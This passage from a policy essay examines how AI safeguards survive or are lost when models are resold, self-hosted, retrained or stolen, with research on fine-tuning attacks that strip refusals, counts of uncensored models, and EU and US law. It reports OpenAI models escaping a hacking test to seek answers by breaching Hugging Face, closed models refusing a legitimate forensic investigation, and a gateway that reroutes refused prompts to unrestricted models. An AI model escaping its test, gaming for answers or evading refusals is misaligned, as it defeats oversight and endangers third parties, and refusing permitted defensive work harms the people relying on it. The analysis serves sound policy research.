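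Neither study measured refusals, so neither shows how much compression weakens safeguards. Slight changes to the weights seem unlikely to affect requests that the model almost always refuses, but they could change its response to borderline ones. An operator that changes host can find out whether safeguards have weakened only by repeating its safety tests on the new service.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5 handled long conversations about suicide and self-harm much worse without a system prompt, but it also refused fewer harmless requests. An operator could cause such a change by moving to a new host and forgetting to copy the system prompt.

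Missing system prompts can also distort comparisons between models. The French website at first ran open-weight models with no system prompt, while closed ones typically had default instructions. If a user found one model more careful than another, the difference might have come from their prompts.

Filters also vary by host. Microsoft turns several on by default, while Google leaves most of them off for recent Gemini models, so changing hosts can add protection as well as remove it. It can also complicate experiments. Naseh and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 on Azure, where Microsoft's filters may have checked the traffic. Because those filters can block answers but don't write them, V3's stock political answers praising Chinese policy almost certainly came from its weights.

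A self-hosted model has no such filters unless the host adds them.

### When the host alters the weights

A host that retrains a model may weaken its refusals by accident or remove them on purpose. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Two were ordinary retraining on harmless material, and seven were deliberate attacks.

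For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 different settings. They kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because a model that agrees to everything is of little use to a criminal if it has lost most of its abilities. Without the limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

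Answers to harmful requests received scores from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing. Every model scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on it. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no extra defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

Harmless retraining also weakened the safeguards, though less than deliberate attacks did. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the average score was 0.35 after harmless retraining and 0.85 after deliberate attacks. A company that retrains a model on its own customer-service records runs this risk, and it might not notice the weakened safeguards if it tests only service quality.

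Training meant to resist tampering helped very little. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They also tested defended models published by other researchers. One of these lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version.

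The defences did better against a much weaker attack. After the researchers tuned one of them for that attack, it reduced the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such training may therefore be useful against mild or accidental changes, even though a determined attacker can overcome it.

Larger models were no safer in early tests. After one kind of attack, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 (versus 0.81 for the 8B version) and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 (versus 0.83 for the 8B version). These results all concern refusals. Hossain and colleagues did not study models that lack dangerous knowledge because their training data was filtered. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, such models resisted retraining for much longer.

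Size has a greater effect on what a model can do after its refusals are gone. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate this by multiplying two measurements. One is the model's accuracy, $A$, on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. The other is compliance, $C$, the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The "safety gap" is the increase in the product when someone removes the safeguards. Removal barely changed accuracy in their experiments, so

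$$\text{safety gap} \approx A\,(C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while altered versions complied with up to 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both models, multiplying that increase by accuracy would give a gap between the original and altered versions of about 0.50 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The measured gap also grew with model size in both the Llama 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

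Most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 with their safeguards in place, whatever their size. Someone who tested only the released versions would conclude that the largest model was hardly more dangerous than the smallest. Dombrowski and colleagues found no evidence in the public documents of Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek that these companies had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

The product of accuracy and compliance rate is only a rough estimate of danger. The two are measured on different questions, and a model that does well on a multiple-choice biology test may be much worse at helping with a weapon. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a model that knew nothing but agreed to everything would score 0.25. The experiments more strongly support the narrower conclusion that refusal training in these models suppressed dangerous knowledge without removing it.

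Removing a model's safeguards no longer takes much skill. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) carries the Financial Times' account of its tests with Alice, an AI safety group. The Financial Times used publicly available software to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about spreading chlorine gas indoors and produced code to steal credit card details.

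The altered models responded in the tests, but the article doesn't establish whether their answers were accurate or would have told a criminal anything new. Google said every open model faces this problem and that it evaluates its own models rigorously before release. A person close to Meta said the company does not release a model it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Both companies have to judge the risk before release because they can't take back the copies afterwards. The software's creator said he removed the safeguards from a newer model, Gemma 4, within 90 minutes of its release.

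Altering a model's weights can make it less reliable as well as more compliant. The AI company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its political censorship and published the result as R1-1776, which censored none of its answers to Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 prompts. The researchers also got full answers from the original R1 to 97.9% of the prompts by changing only the text they gave it, so a host doesn't always need to alter the weights to get past a trained refusal. When two AI judges compared the facts in 600 pairs of answers from the two models, one preferred the original R1 in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%.

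### How many altered models are there?

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of making it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored". By 9 September 2025, it had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, most of which contained one model. The repositories had at least 43 million downloads in total. When the study tested models on unsafe requests, the 20 altered models complied with 74.1% on average and the five unaltered ones with 18.8%.

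*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. The 2025 study found more, but it searched for a wider range of terms, so the lower number doesn't mean that the practice has declined. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October, so the tagged ones made up roughly 0.2% of the site.

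Both counts depend on how people label what they upload. The 2025 search included the word "roleplay", which can pick up models meant for writing fiction. It would also have missed an altered model whose name and description gave no sign of the change. Some accounts convert existing models to other file formats, so the same altered model can appear several times.

Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. One person may download it again for every new machine, while a company can download it once and serve it to thousands of customers. Five accounts were responsible for about 61% of the downloads in the 2025 study.

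The counts are even weaker evidence of how much harm occurs. A novelist may want a model that will write a murder scene, and a security researcher may want one that will analyse malware. Someone with worse intentions may get an answer that is wrong or that a search engine would have provided. But developers receive no records from a model on a private computer, so a lack of reported cases would not be good evidence that harm is rare. The counts do show that altered models are easy to find.

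### Stolen weights

A thief who copied a closed model's weights could do anything with them that the owner of an open-weight model can. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that filters and access rules can't restrain people who have direct access to an open model's weights, and they wouldn't restrain the thief either. A stolen copy of Claude Fable 5, for example, would still have its trained refusals, but not the classifiers that keep most of Mythos 5's hacking ability from Fable's users. Experience with open-weight models suggests that a capable thief could then weaken the refusals too.

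For this reason, developers' safety frameworks, which set out the protections a model needs, tie safeguards against misuse to the security of the weights. Suppose a developer's filters stop 99% of attempts at serious misuse, and there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals the model. Improving the filters to 99.9% would not reduce the risk from theft, because the thief could run the model without them. Better security would not stop a customer who gets past the filters. A developer that relies on filters to make a dangerous model acceptable therefore has to protect the weights for as long as the model remains dangerous.

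A safeguard that keeps knowledge out of a model's training is harder to undo after the weights are stolen, because the thief would first have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

Every additional host is also another place someone could steal the model from. Resale and on-premises systems put the weights on more machines and give more staff some access to them. Google's encrypted memory and secured rooms for Gemini reduce this risk. They also protect the filters indirectly, by making it harder to run the model without its filters.

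Stealing a closed model's weights could give an attacker its capabilities months before open-weight models offer similar ones. The Financial Times reports that open-weight models have historically narrowed the gap with leading closed models within six to 12 months. A head start of several months could be valuable to an attacker while defenders are still using the same model to find and fix their own flaws. Neither closing the attacker's account nor a government order like the one in June 2026 would end it.

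### What happens to each safeguard

In the following table, "survives" means the safeguard arrives with the weights. "Depends" means it works only if the new host, or an operator using its service, provides it. "Lost" means the safeguard no longer restrains whoever controls the weights. The closed-network column assumes an arrangement like Claude Gov's, in which the developer has no access after delivery. A stolen model belongs in the last column because a thief can alter it.

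| Safeguard | Cloud resale | Closed network | Self-hosting, unchanged | Self-hosting, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Survives: the weights are the same | Survives: the weights are the same | Survives: but a user can paste in the missing text | Depends: long retraining on the missing subject can restore it |
| Trained refusals | Survives: the weights are the same | Survives: as trained into the version delivered | Survives: but some prompts get past them | Lost: deliberate tampering removes most of them, and harmless retraining can weaken them |
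| System prompt | Depends: the operator writes it | Depends: the agency or its contractor writes it | Depends: the host has to supply one | Depends: retraining may also make the model less likely to follow it |
| Separate classifiers and fallback | Depends: the host has to run them | Depends: the developer can't run or update them | Depends: the host can add a guard model | Depends: a host that removed refusals on purpose has little reason to add one |
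| Probes | Depends: the host has to connect one to the model's activations | Depends: the host has to connect one to the model's activations | Depends: the host has to obtain or train one | Depends: changed weights may require a new one |
| Rate limits | Depends: the host sets them | Depends: the agency or its contractor sets them | Lost: the host can limit its users but not itself | Lost: the host can limit its users but not itself |
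| Stored records and outside review | Depends: the host may keep them without sharing them with the developer | Depends: the agency or its contractor controls any records | Lost: no outside party receives the requests | Lost: no outside party receives the requests |
| Account bans and identity checks | Depends: the host controls the accounts | Depends: the agency decides who may log in | Lost: nobody can ban the host from its own machine | Lost: nobody can ban the host from its own machine |
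| Withdrawal of the model by its developer | Depends: the host has to cooperate | Lost: the developer can't reach the copy | Lost: the developer can't reach the copy | Lost: the developer can't reach the copy |

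## Who is responsible for each layer, and who should be?

A company that serves an open-weight model decides whether to filter its customers' requests, keep records, or ban abusers. If the company also retrains the model, it may weaken the trained refusals. Yet the main laws on advanced AI place most of their safety duties on the developer that first trained the model.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. The rules apply to the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

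According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must test their models, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines it runs on. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed some other parts of the Act but did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

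A developer keeps these duties even when someone else runs the model. The European Commission (2025) guidelines, published in July, count a model as placed on the market whether customers first get it through an API, a cloud service, a download or a copy on their own machines. A developer that uploads a model to another company's repository is still the provider. A host that only runs someone else's model does not meet the definition of a provider.

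A business that builds a product on the model may be the provider of an "AI system", a separate role whose duties depend on what the product does. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not settle a dispute in Europe like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The Act doesn't distinguish trained-in safeguards from those in the serving stack, and neither kind exempts a model from the rules. A developer may seek an exemption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, citing details such as how it selected the training data. But the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe. Safeguards count only towards the duty to reduce risk. Filtering the training data could help a developer's case if it made the model less capable overall, but the filtering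 in *Deep Ignorance* was designed to preserve general capability.

### The Code of Practice

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to write a framework describing how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, and to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

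Each signatory must state in its framework which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. It must also assess each model before release and keep checking afterwards that the safeguards still work.

The Code gives examples of safeguards from both layers. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions filtering the training data, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists training a model to refuse harmful requests and opening access in stages, starting with registered API users. Data filtering and refusal training affect the weights, while staged access depends on the serving stack. The Code doesn't rank either kind above the other, but it says safeguards should withstand attacks such as hostile retraining, given how the developer releases the model. A developer that publishes its weights therefore can't reasonably rely on a classifier that anyone running the model can leave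 out.

A separate commitment covers the security of the weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that signatories must protect models and physical infrastructure throughout the model's life, including against unauthorised release.

The safety chapter applies only to providers of models, not to companies that build systems on them. It asks providers to consider the software around a model as far as they can foresee it, because that software affects how well safeguards work. It also encourages them to cooperate with licensees and with companies that modify their models, but places no duty on those companies. In a statement published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

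### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that changes someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations.

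The guidelines note that training computation is usually proportional to the number of weights, $N$, multiplied by the amount of training data, $D$. If a company retrains the whole of an existing model, $N$ cancels out:

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{N \times D_{\text{new}}}{N \times D_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

The company therefore reaches the threshold only if it trains on about a third as much data as the developer did. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on 550 billion tokens, so their threshold would be about 183 billion. The researchers' longest attack on them used about 300 million tokens, or one six-hundredth of the threshold.

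The Commission reasons that a modification this large will probably change the model substantially, and that the original developer can't be expected to foresee the new risks. It wants to keep ordinary fine-tuning free of heavy regulation, and acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much a modification damages safeguards. The Financial Times removed the refusals from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes.

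The Commission's two documents also differ on how strictly to apply the figure. The guidelines call it "indicative", so a small but dangerous modification could still count as a significant change in systemic risk. The FAQ says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

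A company that does exceed the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the company must also assess and reduce risk. The guidelines suggest that when a customer fine-tunes a model through its developer's API, control of the weights may help determine who made the modification.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total. The law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

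These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

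SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. A company could rely on refusals, classifiers or both, provided it explains its approach and does what it promised. The law doesn't require anyone to rebuild those classifiers when the model moves to another host.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, the act focuses on large developers, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

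| Rules | Developer | Host | Modifier | Do they treat the two layers differently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered above 10^25 operations, or if the Commission designates the model | Not covered for hosting alone | Covered if the change is significant | No |
| Code of Practice | Covered if it signs | Not covered for hosting alone | Covered if it becomes a provider and signs | No, but the examples include both |
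| SB 53 | Covered above 10^26 operations, with most duties limited to large companies | Not covered for hosting alone | Covered only if it uses that much computation itself | No |
| RAISE Act | Large developers, on terms close to California's | Not covered for hosting alone | On terms close to California's | No |

### A firm that retrains an open-weight model

Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. It uses 3 × 10^21 operations to retrain the model on customer-service conversations, then runs it on its own machines and sells access under its own brand. The retraining used one ten-thousandth of the original training computation, far below the one-third threshold.

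In the EU, the original developer of a systemic-risk model keeps its duties as the provider, because the exemptions for open-source models don't cover such models. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, considers a similar case and concludes that a company doing only modest fine-tuning is the provider of an AI system, not of the model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) is more cautious and suggests that responsibility may shift if the company markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. CMS's reading fits the Commission's test better, since a new brand name doesn't change what a model can do, but no court has settled the point for this example.

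Neither state's law would cover anyone in this case, because training the model took fewer than 10^26 operations. If the original training had taken 3 × 10^26, the developer could be covered, but the firm still would not be.

Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless retraining can weaken refusals. The firm is the only party that can test the new version before selling it, add a classifier or suspend an abusive customer. The original developer may not know that the firm exists. Under the rules on general-purpose models, the firm has no duty to replace the safeguards it has weakened. Other laws might apply, depending on what its customers use the model for.

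If the firm deliberately removed the refusals, the Commission could argue that this significantly changed the systemic risk. The firm could cite the FAQ and reply that it had used far less than a third of the original computation. A clearer rule would require anyone who sells access to a modified model to repeat the relevant safety tests, however little computation the modification took.

### The case for making deployers responsible

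In a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that whether an answer is dangerous often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, can use the same words as an ordinary business email but carry a harmful link or attachment. The model writing the text can't determine where the link will lead, but an email provider can check the link and block the message. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse should mainly be located outside the model.

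*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which Kapoor co-wrote, takes a similar view. It grew out of a meeting of more than 45 specialists and describes safety as at least as much a property of the system as of the model. The deployer, whoever puts the model into use, knows the users, their language and the purpose of the product. For example, a pharmacy chain knows that its assistant should discuss doses, which a homework service may have no reason to allow. With open models and tools, the deployer can also inspect its safeguards and avoid unexpected changes by the developer.

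But many deployers lack the skill or the motive to do this work. François and colleagues report that safety tools often duplicate one another or don't work together. This especially affects users of open models, because most closed models come with some filters already running. Where regulation is unsettled, deployers' main incentive is often to protect their reputation, which is a weak incentive for little-known companies. A criminal who runs a model at home is also a deployer, and won't add safeguards that would stop him from misusing it.

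Supporters answer that better shared tools would reduce the burden on honest deployers and that regulation could require deployers to use them. They would rely on later defences, such as the email provider's filter, to stop criminals. This works when the harm has to pass through a system that someone else controls. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, where one failure could be catastrophic. François and colleagues call the safety of the underlying model "crucial", so their argument supports giving deployers a larger role, but not sole responsibility.

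### The case for protection built into the weights

Those who want developers to build durable protection into the weights start from the case of a dishonest deployer. Once people can download a model, they can leave out every safeguard in the serving stack, so the developer has to act before release. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on biological risks, favours protections that developers add during pretraining, such as the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

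The essay also describes experiments in which researchers added text about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data. Misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%, and most of the benefit remained when they added the text only in the last tenth of training. A developer could therefore apply the method to a partly trained model. However, the experiments measured how the model itself tended to behave, not whether it would help a criminal, and the essay gives no evidence that the effect survives deliberate tampering.

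A legal duty to make weights durably safe would require more than current methods can achieve. No defence in *TAMPERBENCH* withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful, and filtering training data is poorly suited to preventing help with hacking. Read strictly, such a duty could amount to a ban on releasing capable open-weight models. It would also take knowledge away from legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers.

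Developers could still have a duty to use the methods that do work, such as filtering documents about biological threats out of training data. A law could also require developers to test a model with its refusals removed before publishing it. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done this. The case for a duty is strong for narrow areas of biology but much weaker for general skills such as programming.

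### The case for keeping the most capable weights closed

If nobody can make the weights safe enough, a developer can refuse to release them. The Counterfactual identifies three advantages of a closed model: the company that serves it can monitor use, add safeguards, and stop customers from altering the weights. The company can also repair a safeguard after release, as Anthropic did with Fable's classifier in July 2026.

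*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers release weights in stages, and open them fully only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks, because nobody can recall published weights. A licence is little help. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence prohibited. The paper also warns against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

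Keeping one model closed achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable one. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8, which answered Fable's flagged requests at launch. If so, people could already download a model comparable to Opus 4.8, though closed weights still protected the abilities that Fable had beyond it.

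Supporters reply that even a temporary lead is useful, because defenders can use the better model to find and fix flaws first. The length of that lead is uncertain. The Counterfactual puts it at about three months on average, while Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Staged release also needs common standards, which Özcan and colleagues say don't exist. Without them, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

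Closed weights also limit research. Naseh and colleagues could trace R1's censorship to its weights only because DeepSeek had published them. The argument for keeping weights closed is therefore most convincing for the few models that are well ahead of every open one, and it weakens as open models catch up.

### Hugging Face's breach and the case for customer control

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a hacking test broke into servers at Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing site. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the models were looking for the test's answers.

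Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to use AI models to reconstruct an attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant sending the models real attack commands and malicious code. The company first used leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

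Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its systems. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

Supporters of customer control say the case shows that the party with the most at stake should decide what its model may do. Cisco Talos, a security research group, calls this "operational sovereignty". It wants the organisation that uses the model to control the safeguards, and doesn't propose abandoning them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". He also has a commercial interest, since his company's business depends on open models.

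Attackers are customers too. Cisco Talos suggests a gateway that detects refusals from a cloud model and sends the same prompts to an unrestricted one. The unauthorised platform in the chikungunya case did almost exactly this when Claude would refuse a biology question. A developer that let every customer switch off its safeguards would be trusting Cisco Talos and that platform equally.

The breach is also evidence for safeguards in the serving stack. OpenAI had reduced its protections for the test, and says in its technical report on the incident that the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The consultancy Forrester notes that the attacking side had reduced safeguards while the defending side had restrictive ones. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

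Advocates of customer control respond that restrictions on hosted models slow defenders at the worst moment and do little to stop attackers who can already download an open model. This argument is persuasive for tasks that open models do well. Where a closed model is clearly better, verified access is a reasonable compromise, although a security team still depends on the host's approval and must send sensitive evidence to another company's machines.

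Cisco Talos notes that the processors needed to run a model privately can take months to obtain, and that few security teams have staff who can run such a system. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open models is its business. Smaller organisations might share a model through an industry group, as Cisco Talos suggests, but the members would have to agree on its rules and might all need it during the same attack.

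### Who gains power from each arrangement?

The location of a safeguard also affects who can use it for other purposes. A company that stores requests to detect hackers could search them for journalists' sources or a competitor's plans, and a government could demand the records. The company can also end users' access to a model. In June 2026, a single government order to Anthropic ended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for users around the world. If a few companies serve most of the capable models, a few decisions can affect a large share of users.

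These powers are easier to limit than to remove. Laws can require a government to publish its reason and allow an appeal before it suspends a model. Customers can hold their own records, as under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and companies can tell users whenever a safeguard changes an answer. But customers that depend on a hosted model still need the host's cooperation, and most can't check what the host does with their traffic.

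Training lets a developer shape a model's behaviour wherever the model runs, but the developer can't use the weights to watch people or ban one person. R1's political censorship persisted on machines that DeepSeek didn't control. A developer could also train a model to favour its own products or avoid criticism of its government, and a company that installed the model might never notice.

With closed weights, outsiders can't study or retrain the model, so a developer that also serves its model decides both how it behaves and who may use it. Open weights make this power easier to challenge. Perplexity, for example, retrained R1 to remove its censorship. But the same freedom lets others remove refusals that protect people from serious harm.

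Customer control moves some of that power to businesses and government agencies, but not necessarily to the people their work affects. The Palestinians whose phone calls Unit 8200 stored on Azure were not Microsoft's customers and had no say in the settings. If the unit had run everything on its own machines, no host could have stepped in as Microsoft did.
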